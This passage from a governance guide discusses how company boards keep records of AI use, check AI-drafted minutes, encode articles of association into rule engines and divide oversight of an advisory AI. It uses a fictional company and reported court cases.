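1. Switch off automatic deletion in the advisory AI, the meeting assistant and the company's own logs.
2. Tell directors and managers to keep their AI conversations about the deal, including any in personal accounts.
3. Export the relevant conversations with their dates, and save the system prompt and the model's version number.
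4. Ask the AI vendor in writing to keep whatever it holds.

Personal accounts are the most likely gap in a legal hold, because the company can't search them and a director may be embarrassed to admit using one. Katten advises naming both company and consumer AI tools in the hold notice. A hold can't recover data that was never stored, so a company whose AI provider keeps no data depends entirely on its own log.

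American courts can order measures to repair the harm if a company carelessly loses electronic evidence. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. The lost material must also be relevant. Katten reports that, in another ruling in the OpenAI litigation, the court declined to punish the loss of AI conversations that had no bearing on the case.

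### Minutes written by AI

Minutes record who attended a board meeting, what the board decided and, briefly, why. They are not meant to record everything people said. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires companies to keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years. Once the chair has signed the minutes, a court will accept them as evidence of what happened.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript of a three-hour meeting contains about 27,000 words, compared with perhaps 1,500 in the minutes. If the software gets 2% of the words wrong, the transcript will have about 540 errors. Most will be harmless, but one could be a missing "not" in "we should not rely on the forecast", which would reverse the meaning.

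Software can also attribute a remark to the wrong person, especially when several directors share one microphone or talk over one another. If it records the chair as giving the finance director's warning about debt, the chair appears to have known of a danger she never mentioned.

An AI summary can be wrong even when the transcript is accurate. Suppose a director asks, "Can the bank demand its money back early?" because she doesn't know, and the AI writes that she "raised concerns about the bank's right to early repayment". The minute makes her look as though she knew of the problem and voted for the deal anyway, which matters because directors who have cause for suspicion must investigate. An AI can also make the board look more thorough than it was by recording two minutes of talk as "a detailed discussion of the risks".

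Recording may also change what directors are willing to say. Good evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings would become public after a delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that members then prepared more thoroughly, but also found signs that they conformed more. On the paper's measure of influence, the benefit from preparation was the larger effect.

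A company's transcripts will normally stay private unless there is a dispute, so the effect on its board could be weaker. But Tarnbrook's directors can be sued personally, which gives them more reason to be careful about what they say on a recording. A new director who suspects the chief executive's forecast is nonsense may well decide not to say so. The board would then lose the challenge that protects it from bad advice, whether from managers or from an AI.

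If a board uses a meeting assistant, the chair should announce it at the start and switch it off when lawyers give advice. The company secretary should also take short notes, so that the AI's draft can be checked against more than memory. The secretary corrects the draft, the chair reviews it, and the directors approve the final text at their next meeting. Tarnbrook should then delete the recording and the transcript on a fixed schedule, unless a legal hold applies. If it keeps them, an opponent can compare the transcript with the approved minutes and ask why the company left out anything that is missing.

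### How much to keep

Directors need records to prove that they checked the AI's advice, most of all in Germany, where the burden of proof is on them. But an opponent can use each extra record against them. For example, a log of the AI warning about early repayment helps the directors' defence if the board dealt with the warning, but seriously damages it if nobody read the warning.

Recent guidance to American prosecutors has made it riskier for companies to keep few records of their AI use. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what an AI system did and of what people instructed, decided and were warned about when using it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that they should also assess whether a company can justify zero data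 retention. The guidance creates no new legal duty and requires no particular way of keeping records, but a company that stores nothing can now expect prosecutors to ask why.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep little: brief minutes, no AI logs | Few stray remarks for an opponent to find | Directors can't prove what they checked, and others' emails and memories fill the gap |
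| Keep everything: all prompts, answers and transcripts | The company can reconstruct almost any event | High cost, more leaks, less candour and many remarks that look bad out of context |
| Keep a decision record: the question, the checks and the board's reasons | Directors can show their own judgment in a page | Somebody has to write it honestly, and it omits most of the detail |

Keeping few records is riskier than it looks. Krafton's messages survived even though its chief executive's ChatGPT logs did not, and a Delaware court can order a company that lacks proper minutes to produce other records that serve the same purpose. A policy of keeping everything suits a bank's trading desk better than a board, because a board makes a few large decisions and its members need to speak freely.

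A decision record is the best choice for most boards, with three additions. First, the board should record its reasons even when it follows the AI's advice, which some versions don't require, because otherwise agreeing becomes the easy option. Second, the company should file the answers the board relied on, with the model version and the list of documents, because a minute alone can't prove what the AI's answer was. Third, the company should keep the basic log of who asked what and how often, so that managers can't quietly pick the answer they like best out of ten. It can delete the remaining drafts on a schedule that the board sets before any dispute arises.

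For Tarnbrook's takeover, the minute might read:

> **Item 6: Proposed acquisition**
>
> The directors confirmed that they had read the managers' paper, the valuation and the loan agreement. The company secretary had asked the board's advisory AI for the main risks of the deal five times, in two wordings, and had checked the six claims most important to the decision against the source documents. One claim was wrong, as the AI gave the interest rate as 5.8% instead of 8.5%. One of the five answers identified the lender's right to demand early repayment if profits fall, which the secretary confirmed in the loan agreement. The AI recommended approval. The board did not accept the recommendation as it stood, because early repayment after a poor year could leave the company unable to pay its debts. The board approved the acquisition on condition that the lender gives up its right to demand early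 repayment and that the company's solicitors confirm that the articles permit total borrowing of £48 million. The AI's five answers, the model version and the list of documents it searched are filed with the board papers.

The minute takes less than 60 seconds to read and gives a court the board's own reason for its decision. It doesn't record who said what, so a director could raise a doubt and then drop it without this being recorded. It mentions the solicitors but doesn't repeat any legal advice, which belongs in a separate privileged note.

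The minute must describe only checks that the secretary has done. If it recorded five queries to the AI but the log showed only one, an opponent would use the discrepancy to attack everything else in the minutes, and Tarnbrook would have been better off not mentioning the checks.

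## Building the articles of association into the system

In early 2025, two of the three directors of Lanmar, an Australian defence consultancy, wanted to get rid of the third. Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor thought Drew Landes contributed too little, and they asked ChatGPT how to deal with him. ChatGPT treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director and controlled a third of the shares. *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, describes the document ChatGPT produced, "HR problem resolution", which ended with removing Landes from management and leaving him as more of a passive shareholder.

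The two directors acted on much of this. They demanded that Landes hand over the company's finances, told its bankers not to speak to him and kept him out of a large naval tender. Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not staff, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

On 10 July 2026, in *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court held that the pair's conduct was oppressive. They had shut Landes out of management without giving his company a chance to sell its shares on reasonable terms. The judge appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar, including theirs. He wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law.

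Mark Neely's *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also cited a clause of Lanmar's constitution that did not exist, crediting an article by the law firm Clayton Utz. Cole and Cooper's detailed account of the judgment does not mention this.

The quarrel began before the two men used ChatGPT. They had already texted each other that Landes "needs to go", and Lawyerly reports that they relied on ChatGPT only in part. But they took no legal advice. Krafton's chief executive, by contrast, ignored warnings from his lawyers, though QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) draws much the same lesson from his case, that AI is no substitute for a qualified lawyer.

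Anyone with a copy of the constitution could have found that a clause was missing, but the document alone would not have corrected the bigger mistake of applying employment law to a dispute between owners. A company that wants its AI to follow the rules therefore has to work out which rules apply before choosing how to encode them.

### Which rules bind a board

Section 171 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to obey the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. The constitution includes the articles and certain shareholder decisions, so an AI given only the articles may miss a resolution that changes the answer. Boards also have to respect their own policies and contracts with shareholders.

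| Rule | Example at Tarnbrook | What a program would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, meaning the activities the company may pursue | The company may only make and sell packaging | What the competitor does, and whether that counts as packaging |
| Borrowing limit | Debt may not exceed 1.5 times capital and reserves | Which debts count, and the current figures |
| Quorum, the minimum number of directors for a valid meeting | Five of the eight directors | Who is present, and who may be counted |
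| Conflicts of interest | A director with a material interest in a deal may not vote on it | Every director's interests, including any that a director has not declared |
| Matters reserved for shareholders | Borrowing above the limit | Whether the shareholders have approved it, and up to what amount |
| Shareholders' agreement | The founding family may veto any purchase above £25 million | The agreement itself, which may be private |
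| Board policy | Every purchase above £10 million needs an independent valuation | The policy, and any exceptions the board has made |

Most British companies formed since October 2009 have no restriction on their objects, because the law now allows any activity that the articles do not rule out. Older companies may still have one. The restriction was originally in a separate document, the memorandum, and the law now treats it as part of the articles. A search of the current articles could easily miss the restriction if nobody has copied it into them.

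Breaking one of these rules doesn't necessarily undo the transaction. If Tarnbrook's directors borrow more than the articles allow, section 40 of the Companies Act normally protects a lender who acted in good faith, and the lender does not have to check the articles first. Tarnbrook would have to honour the loan, and the directors might have to compensate the company for any loss. The shareholders could forgive the breach by majority vote, not counting the directors' own shares. A shareholder who found out before Tarnbrook signed could ask a court to stop the loan. A warning from the AI is therefore much more useful if it comes before Tarnbrook signs.

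Breaking a shareholders' agreement can have even worse consequences than breaking the articles. Mondaq's *Lessons From Dexus V Australia Pacific Airports* describes how Dexus, an investment manager, tried to sell part of its holding in the owner of Melbourne Airport. Dexus disclosed the company's confidential information to possible buyers without the protections that the shareholders had agreed. In May 2026 a court upheld the company's default notice. Unless Dexus wins an appeal, it will have to sell its whole A$4.5 billion stake to the other shareholders.

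The AI also needs instructions on which document prevails when two conflict. Mondaq's *Shareholder Oppression* explains that an Australian company's constitution operates as a contract between the company, its members, its directors and its secretary, but cannot override the mandatory parts of the Corporations Act. A Federal Court of Australia judgment quotes a shareholders' deed that prevails over the company's constitution wherever the two differ and requires special shareholder approval for a list of actions. An AI given only that company's constitution could give the board wrong advice even if it quoted the constitution accurately.

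Some shareholder expectations are not in any binding document. Lanmar's owners had informal principles about sharing work and profits, which everyone agreed were not legally binding. Justice Black still found that the majority acted oppressively by abandoning an earlier understanding about dividends. English courts can also protect a minority shareholder from unfair treatment even when the majority follows the articles exactly. A program that checks only the binding rules would not flag the majority's conduct in either situation.

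### How a definition decides the borrowing question

Tarnbrook's board approved the takeover on condition that its solicitors confirm that the articles permit total borrowing of £48 million. Suppose the articles say that borrowing may not exceed 1.5 times capital and reserves without the shareholders' approval. Capital and reserves are £30 million, so the limit is £45 million. The rule fits into a few lines of code:

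```
borrowing = existing_debt + new_loan
limit = 1.5 * capital_and_reserves

if borrowing <= limit:
    print("Within the limit")
elif borrowing <= amount_shareholders_approved:
    print("Above the limit, but shareholders approved it")
else:
    print("Needs shareholder approval")
```

The existing debt of £20 million and the new loan of £28 million bring borrowing to £48 million, and the program prints "Needs shareholder approval". The solicitors cannot give the confirmation the board asked for, and Tarnbrook has to call a shareholders' meeting before it can take the loan.

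But suppose £4 million of the existing debt consists of leases on lorries and warehouses, and the articles define borrowing in a way that leaves leases out. The first line should then read:

```
borrowing = existing_debt - leases + new_loan
```

The total falls to £44 million, and the program prints "Within the limit", although the rest of the code and Tarnbrook's debts are unchanged. Using the everyday meaning of "borrowing" would have made the company ask its shareholders for permission it did not need. If a company's articles do count leases as borrowing, leaving them out would let the directors exceed their powers.

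Real articles often adjust the figures in other ways. They may include the debts of subsidiaries, subtract cash in the bank or exclude *goodwill*, the part of a past purchase price that exceeded the value of the assets acquired. The table shows how some of these choices would affect Tarnbrook if the competitor had £3 million of bank debt and Tarnbrook had £5 million in cash and £2 million of goodwill.

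| Definition in the articles | Borrowing | Limit | Does the loan need shareholder approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debts count | £48 million | £45 million | Yes |
| Leases do not count | £44 million | £45 million | No |
| Leases do not count, but a new subsidiary's bank debt does | £47 million | £45 million | Yes |
| All debts count, less cash | £43 million | £45 million | No |
| Leases do not count, and capital excludes goodwill | £44 million | £42 million | Yes |

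Compliance also depends on when the limit applies. If it applies only when the company borrows, total borrowings of £44 million are within it. If it applies at all times, a loss of £700,000 would reduce capital and reserves to £29.3 million and the limit to £43.95 million, putting Tarnbrook in breach even if it borrowed nothing more. The program above would detect this only if somebody ran it again with the new figures.

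A program can at least show the definition it applies. Instead of printing only "Within the limit", it could list the £16 million of bank loans and the new £28 million it counted, the £4 million of leases it left out, and the number of the article that sets this rule. A finance director could then spot a misclassified debt, and a solicitor could challenge the reading of the article, which is a far better use of a solicitor's time than checking the arithmetic.

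### Five ways to give the AI the rules

The simplest method is to give the model the text of the articles. When a director asks about the loan, a retrieval step finds the borrowing article and passes it to the model with the question. The usual danger is that the search misses a relevant article. The borrowing limit might be in article 92 and the definition of borrowing in article 2, which the search may miss because it doesn't mention takeovers or loans. Tarnbrook's articles probably run to about 50 pages, which current models can read in one go, so it would be safer to supply all of them every time, though the model may still misapply them.

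Supplying the text also makes invented clauses easy to catch. Tarnbrook could tell the model to quote any article it cites, and ordinary software could then search the current articles for the quoted words and reject the answer if they are missing. This check would have caught a fictitious clause like the one in the Lanmar reports, but it would not catch a real clause that is irrelevant to the question.

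A second method is to put the rule in the system prompt, for example "Never recommend total borrowing above £45 million." This is quick, but the model may not follow the rule every time, and this wording leaves out the exception for shareholder approval. It also fixes a number that should change with the company's capital. If reserves rise by £4 million, the true limit becomes £51 million, but the AI will still advise against loans that the articles allow.

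A *rule engine* avoids the first of these problems. It is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, like the borrowing program, and it gives the same answer to the same facts every time. But its answer can be wrong if the facts it receives are wrong. For example, if a language model extracts last year's debt figure from the board papers instead of the current one, the engine will apply its rules correctly but calculate the wrong total.

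The connection between the two programs can also fail. If a director asks, "Can we afford this deal?", the model may discuss interest payments and never call the rule engine, because nobody mentioned the articles. Or it may call the engine, receive "Needs shareholder approval" and soften this to "You may wish to inform shareholders." Tarnbrook could prevent both failures by running the engine on every proposal, whatever the directors ask, and printing its result separately from the model's advice.

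A fourth method puts *hard limits* on what an AI agent can do. Some agents can send emails, circulate resolutions or prepare payments, and the company can withhold the permissions they would need to do harm. An agent with no access to the signing software can't sign the loan, even by mistake. When two competitors license the same AI, Kindylidi recommends building data restrictions into the software so that the AI cannot use one company's information when it advises the other.

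Hard limits do not establish whether an action has proper authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's own controls may determine what an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts. If Tarnbrook lets an agent draw up to £5 million from an existing bank facility, the software can block a request for £6 million, but it cannot detect that the board approved the facility at a meeting without a quorum.

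Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would tie each AI system to a responsible person, together with digital legal documents that a computer would check at the moment of each action. These documents would include fixed clauses, but the design also provides for "semantic evaluation" of what words mean. A rule engine cannot do this, so vague terms remain a difficulty for the proposal. The authors are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

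Hard limits help less with an advisory AI than with an agent that trades or pays bills, because an AI with no permission to sign anything can still wrongly tell the board that the articles permit a loan.

The last method is formal verification by mathematical proof. A specialist might prove, for example, that the borrowing program never prints "Within the limit" when borrowing exceeds 1.5 times capital and reserves. A proof covers every combination of figures, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. But if the programmer has misunderstood whether leases count as borrowing, the proof will only show that the program applies the wrong definition consistently.

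Verification can also reveal problems that arise when rules interact. Suppose Tarnbrook needs five of its eight directors for a quorum, and a director with a conflict does not count towards it. If four directors own shares in the competitor, only four count towards the quorum, and the board cannot validly decide on the takeover. A tool that checks the possible combinations could find this deadlock while the company is still drafting its articles. Tarnbrook could then add a provision that sends such decisions to the shareholders.

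A company of Tarnbrook's size probably does not need mathematical proofs for a ten-line borrowing rule that a solicitor and an accountant can read together. It would get most of the benefit from giving the model the complete articles and using a small rule engine for borrowing, quorum and approval thresholds. Those rules depend on numbers and recorded votes, which software handles well.

### Terms that need judgment

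Many company rules contain words that no program can apply without help. Lawyers often leave a word vague on purpose because they cannot foresee every case. If Tarnbrook's articles bar a director with a "material" interest from voting, a programmer has to decide whether £3,000 of shares in the competitor is material. The answer may depend on the director's wealth, the size of the deal and whether the director expects a job afterwards.

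The company could replace the word with a number, as many do, and bar any director who owns at least 1% of the other company from voting. Anyone can apply this rule, but it gives odd results. A director with a £4.5 million stake in a £500 million company (0.9%) may vote, but one with a £1,000 stake in a £100,000 company (1%) may not. A company that rewrites its articles to suit its software will probably get more results like these.

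Large sums can depend on how a judge interprets an open term. HSF Kramer's *Commercial litigation update June 2026* (2026) reports that the judge in the Dexus case had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to force a sale, and found a "material irremediable breach". A judge may have to interpret even an apparently plain word. Mullins Lawyers' *The $100 million word* describes a Queensland contract under which a property developer "must" finish and complete the sale by a certain date. The developer missed the date and tried to use its own delay to get out of the contract, but the judge held that "must" created a binding obligation.

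Horst Eidenmüller, a legal scholar, claims that robots can conform to rules but cannot follow them. Conforming means behaving as the rule requires, as the borrowing program does, while following a rule means acting because of it, which takes some grasp of its purpose. The distinction matters in practice for a board.

Suppose Tarnbrook sells its factory for £10 million and rents it back for 20 years. It has raised cash and taken on long-term payments, much as if it had borrowed. If the articles don't count leases as borrowing, the program adds nothing to the borrowing total. Tarnbrook's directors would know, or ought to, that shareholders wanted the limit to keep the company from taking on more debt than it can afford. They might still go ahead, but they would see that they needed to explain their decision.

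English law expects directors to consider purpose as well as wording. In *Eclairs v JKX* (2015), the articles of an oil company let its board restrict the voting rights of shareholders who failed to answer questions about their shares. The board used this power to stop opponents from voting at a general meeting, which the UK Supreme Court held was an improper purpose. A rule engine would have classed the answers as incomplete and allowed the restriction.

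Language models weaken Eidenmüller's claim somewhat, because they can discuss what a borrowing limit is for and may well object to the factory sale. Whether or not this amounts to understanding, a model may raise the point in one answer and omit it from the next. Tarnbrook's directors therefore cannot rely on the AI to consider a rule's purpose, any more than they can rely on the rule engine to do so.

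*Inspired Medical v S Mohindra* (2026) bears on whether a board could simply ask a language model what "material" means. In that case, a dispute over the term "medical centre" in a lease, the Queensland Supreme Court rejected ChatGPT's answers. According to HSF Kramer, the court reasoned that interpreting a contract depends on context, that the questions to ChatGPT had supplied too little of it, and that deciding what the lease meant was ultimately for the court.

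A company could answer the complaint about context by giving the model the whole lease and the history of the negotiations, but the point about who decides would still stand. If Tarnbrook's AI classifies a director's interest as immaterial and a judge later disagrees, the judge's reading prevails and the director should not have voted.

Some American judges are more open to the idea. In a dispute over whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, Judge Newsom wrote a 31-page separate opinion on whether language models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, according to National Law Review. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* recounts that he had a clerk ask ChatGPT after dictionaries left him unsatisfied. His discussion did not affect the result, which the court reached on other grounds.

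In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues oppose the practice and advise readers not to accept the models' answers on trust. Evidence that the answers change when a question is reworded supports them, since the scope of a legal term should not depend on how somebody asks about it. Judge Newsom was looking for the ordinary meaning of a common word, but article 2 of Tarnbrook's articles defines "borrowing", so how most people use the word is irrelevant there.

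In her dissertation, *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, Romanova (2025) argues that laws for people do not suit autonomous machines, which need a separate "algorithmic law" in a form that computers can apply. She thinks existing software libraries that measure bias are enough to build a tiny "digital director" for questions of fairness and non-discrimination.

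A program can check whether women hold 40% of the seats on a board, but somebody has to choose a measure of fairness before it can calculate whether an appointment was fair. Romanova's proposal would move that choice from the boardroom to whoever writes the algorithmic law. The proposal also concerns machines that manage companies themselves, and she says no country has yet legislated for these. Tarnbrook's directors remain subject to the law for people.

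For now, the rule engine should have a third answer besides yes and no. When it reaches an open term, it could print "A person must decide whether this interest is material" and name the company secretary. A language model can help by finding earlier cases in the minutes and setting out the arguments on each side. The secretary should record the decision and the reason for it, which will make the next case easier and help the board treat its members consistently.

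### When the rules change

An encoded rule can become wrong when shareholders amend the articles. If Tarnbrook's shareholders vote to raise the borrowing limit from 1.5 to 2 times capital and reserves, the limit rises from £45 million to £60 million. Until somebody edits the code, the program will still require shareholder approval for a loan that no longer needs it. Lowering the limit would be more dangerous, because the program would then approve loans that the articles forbid.

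Courts, as well as shareholders, can change a constitution. In *Ugle v South West Aboriginal Medical Service Limited*, Colvin (2026) dealt with a dispute inside an Australian health charity, partly over how to read the constitution's rules on directors' terms. Mondaq's *Minority Members’ Rights In Focus* reports that the court then modified the constitution, including the election process, the directors' terms and the rules on *proxies*, who vote on behalf of absent members. A company secretary who updated the AI only after shareholder votes would have missed these changes.

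The litigation produced three judgments between February and April 2026. During such a dispute, there may be no settled rule to encode. The system should then mark the rule as disputed and refer every question about it to a lawyer.

A rule in the articles can change in effect without being amended. In 2019 a new international accounting standard put most leases on companies' balance sheets as liabilities. If a company's articles defined borrowing by reference to its accounts, the change could have increased its total borrowing even if it took on no new debt. Other articles prevent this by applying the accounting rules as they stood on a certain date. The programmer has to know which kind Tarnbrook has, because the finance system will normally supply figures under the current standard.

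Software developers keep a history of every change to their code, called *version control*, and a company can do the same with its rules. For each one, Tarnbrook should store the article's text, the code, the date the rule took effect and the names of the people who approved the translation. When the articles change, the work might go like this:

1. The company secretary records the new text and the date from which it applies.
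2. A solicitor writes down what the rule means in plain words, including every definition it relies on.
3. A programmer changes the code, and someone else runs it on cases with known answers.
4. The solicitor and the finance director approve the new version, and the company keeps the old one.

The known cases should include borrowing of exactly £45 million. That amount is allowed if the articles say that debt may not exceed the limit, but not if they say that it must stay below the limit. In the code, the difference is one character, `<=` or `<`, and a tester who tries only £44 million and £48 million will not catch the wrong choice.

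Old versions matter because courts judge a decision by the rules in force when the directors made it. If someone challenges the loan in 2029, Tarnbrook will need the 2026 limit and the 2026 definition of borrowing. Dates also help when a change is pending. If a board meets on Monday to approve a loan for Friday, and shareholders vote on the limit on Wednesday, the board needs to know which version the program used.

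Programmers can also change a rule by accident while fixing something else. If one of them tidies the code and deletes the line that subtracts leases, the system would apply a stricter borrowing limit than Tarnbrook's shareholders voted for. Running the known cases after every code edit, not only after amendments to the articles, would catch this.

### The DAO

In all of these examples, the articles remain in force whatever the program prints. In 2016 thousands of investors tried doing without a separate text. They put about $150 million worth of ether, a digital currency, into an investment fund called The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation. It had no board. Its members would vote on investments, and a program on the Ethereum network would hold the money and carry out the votes. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any explanation of it in words.

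The code let members leave and take their share with them, but it did two steps in the wrong order. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this:

1. The attacker's program asked to withdraw its share.
2. The DAO's code checked the balance and sent the money.
3. On receiving the money, the attacker's program immediately asked again.
4. The DAO's code had not yet reduced the balance, so it paid again.

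By repeating these steps, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The code ran as written, but its programmers had not intended it to allow this. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code permitted them. A court might well have rejected that argument, but the fund's own terms gave it some support. The fund had no article limiting members' withdrawals to their own share, which the other investors could have invoked.

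The code also kept the attacker from spending the money right away, which gave people time to respond. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. The network split in two because a minority objected to rewriting the record and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

Möslein predicted that rules for machine directors would move into software, and The DAO is a warning against letting them exist only there. Kindylidi reports that some researchers have suggested combining such organisations with AI. In the simplest version, the AI would decide for members, which would ensure a quorum. A more advanced version could manage the funds and release money for advertising or research by itself. An AI whose decisions nobody can fully predict would then be making payments that are hard to reverse.

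Tarnbrook is much safer as long as it treats its program as an interpretation of the articles. If a bug lets through a loan of £480 million, the articles still forbid it. The opposite error could cause harm sooner, for example if the company connects the program to its bank account and a faulty update blocks a permitted loan on the day wages are due. Somebody must have the power to overrule the program, and the board should decide who before the system goes live. It could require two named people, one of them a director, to check the articles and record why the program was wrong.

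## Dividing the work of supervision

Tarnbrook now needs people to test its advisory AI, check the answers, manage access, read the logs and overrule the borrowing program when it is wrong. Its eight directors meet eight times a year and can't do all of this. Many organisations have not decided who should do this work.

Dotto (2026), in *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, surveyed company secretaries and similar staff for their professional body, the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland. Of 73 respondents, 38 said that management alone oversaw AI, 18 named a board committee and 17 the full board. The survey also asked who would be legally accountable for an AI-related disclosure error, and 29 answers named the board, 28 management and nine the vendor. Dotto nevertheless describes responsibility as "overwhelmingly anchored in the board". The survey covered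 all of an organisation's AI, and some answers came from charities and public bodies.

### What directors can hand to others

Directors can usually hand over a task if a second person could repeat it and get the same result. Anyone with the loan agreement can confirm that the interest rate is 8.5%, so a director doesn't have to. Whether £48 million of debt is a risk worth taking has no answer that somebody could look up. The directors have to do four things themselves:

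- decide whether the board uses AI, and for what;
- read the papers that could change their vote;
- follow up any warning that reaches them;
- reach their own reasons and vote on them.

| Who | Main tasks at Tarnbrook | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Approves the AI policy and makes the decisions | Meets too rarely to run tests |
| Audit committee | Approves the tool and changes to its system prompt; receives test results | Cannot decide for the other directors how far to trust a piece of advice |
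| Chair | Makes sure directors disclose their use of AI before a vote | May personally favour the proposal |
| Company secretary | Maintains the prompt and document store; checks important claims | May depend on executives for pay and promotion |
| General counsel, the company's senior lawyer | Handles privilege, legal holds and the meaning of the articles | Also advises the managers |
| Security team | Controls access and responds to leaks | Cannot judge whether the advice is good |
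| Internal audit, staff who check the company's own controls | Chooses the test questions, inspects the logs and reviews everyone else's work | Cannot independently review work it did itself |
| Outside assessor | Tests the tool before the company adopts it, and occasionally afterwards | Sees only what the company and vendor provide |

Internal audit chooses the test questions because a company secretary who wrote the prompt, picked the questions and marked the answers would be checking their own work. Outside assessments of AI are still uncommon. Only 20 of Dotto's 73 respondents said their organisation had commissioned one.

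A committee can do much of the detailed work. The Australian Institute of Company Directors recommends in *AI use by directors and boards* (2026) that committees agree the limits of their AI use with the board. Under the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), the board should still apply its "collective mind" to a committee's recommendations. If Tarnbrook's audit committee reports that the tool passed its tests, another director should at least ask which questions it got wrong.

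### When managers control the tool

Non-executive directors use an advisory AI partly to challenge managers, but those managers often choose the tool, pay for it and supply its documents. This can cause problems even when the managers are honest. For example, a finance director who finds the tool's warnings repetitive may ask for shorter answers, which may then omit the warning about early repayment.

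The Star case shows how managers can control what a board learns. Mondaq reports that Paula Martin removed information about Suncity, the largest junket operator, from a draft board paper that one of her team had written. An AI tool that received only the final paper could not have found the missing passage.

Martin was Star's company secretary and also an executive, with the title of chief legal and risk officer, according to JD Supra's *The Star Decision*. Putting the company secretary in charge of the system prompt is a good safeguard at many companies, but it works only if the secretary can safely displease the executives, so it would have been a poor one at Star.

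King V has useful rules on this, although they are not about AI. The company secretary should report to the board, through its chair, on work that supports the board. The board should approve the secretary's appointment, pay and any removal. The head of internal audit should likewise be independent of management and report to the audit committee's chair. Under these rules, Tarnbrook's secretary could refuse a finance director's request to change the prompt without risking dismissal by that director.

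The board's tool should also search documents that managers do not write, such as internal audit reports and letters from the external auditor, regulators and lenders. Star's bank had sent a warning letter, which Bekier knew about and did not pursue. If such letters went into the board's document store automatically, directors could find them without waiting for an executive to mention them.

Managers should not be able to read directors' questions either. If Tarnbrook's finance director learns on Tuesday that three directors have asked about early repayment, she can prepare a polished answer for Thursday. The preparation may improve her answer, but directors who know she reads their questions may start asking gentler ones.

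Managers can still run the purchase, as long as the audit committee sees which tools they rejected and why. On a British board the chief executive is also a director, so the board can't treat them as an outsider. Executives can reasonably use the tool like everyone else, provided they can't configure it or read their colleagues' conversations.

Even a well-protected tool will read papers that managers wrote with AI. Lumsden (2026), in *AI governance*, argues that boards must understand how AI shapes the information they receive. Tarnbrook's directors should therefore know which model helped to write the takeover paper before they ask another model to criticise it.

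### What the published guidance covers

The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, published on 9 November 2026, covers the records and technology of board meetings. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) draws on it and adds the law firm's own advice. The German guidance is *The use of artificial intelligence within the supervisory board* (2026), from the Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex.

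| | UK institute's note, with Clifford Chance's advice | German commission | King V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Recordings, transcripts, papers and AI tools at board meetings | The supervisory board's own use of AI | All of the organisation's technology |
| Who is responsible | A named person, who can switch the meeting tools off | Named people, under rules the supervisory board makes | The board, which may delegate oversight to a committee |
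| Directors' own use | Approved tools only, with training | Secure company tools for confidential work, and basic knowledge for every member | No separate provision |
| Human control | A person corrects AI notes before they become minutes | Directors question the results and remain responsible | Oversight and override in proportion to the risk |
| Managers' influence over the board's tool | Not covered | Close cooperation with management | Not covered for AI, but the company secretary and internal audit should be independent |

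None of this guidance is law. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains that King V is voluntary, though South African listing rules require listed companies to adopt some of it and explain how they apply the rest. The German commission's paper is not part of the country's governance code. In August 2026 the commission proposed a shorter code with no new recommendations, according to the Audit Committee Institute's *Änderungsvorschläge zum Deutschen Corporate Governance Kodex veröffentlicht* (2026).

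The German paper describes three stages of use. In the first, AI does routine work, such as summaries and draft minutes. In the second, it helps with analysis, for example by searching long documents for anomalies. In the most advanced stage, it helps the board test strategic ideas by running scenarios or helping to value a takeover target. The commission says that boards need not follow this order and may combine the stages.

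The stages help a board decide where to start, but they are a poor guide to how much checking each piece of the AI's work needs. A summary counts as routine, yet one that omits the lender's right to demand early repayment could do more damage than a weak scenario that the directors discuss and reject.

The commission and Clifford Chance differ mainly in emphasis. The commission urges boards to start using AI now and expects that not using it will become harder to justify. Clifford Chance concentrates on what could go wrong in a meeting and advises switching recording off for sensitive discussions. The positions are compatible because a board can use AI to prepare for a meeting without using it during the meeting.

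The German commission's advice on managers is more questionable. It says AI systems should ideally draw on tools the company already has and that the two boards should align their AI rules, but it doesn't discuss the conflict of interest. Ecovis' *AI in the Supervisory Board* considers both boards responsible for selecting and reviewing AI systems. A supervisory board could reconcile the two views by using the company's platform but writing its own prompt and running its own tests.

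Neither King V nor the German paper sets out what to test when a vendor changes the model, and Clifford Chance doesn't mention it. Dotto's report for the UK institute comes closer because it calls for monitoring, version records and a way for people to override the system.

### What *Rogers v McDonald's* requires

*Rogers v McDonald's Australia*, an Australian ruling that some commentary treats as having filled part of this gap, is much narrower than Neely suggests. Neely writes that it sets four requirements "for any AI tool in use": traceability, testability, confidentiality and human supervision.

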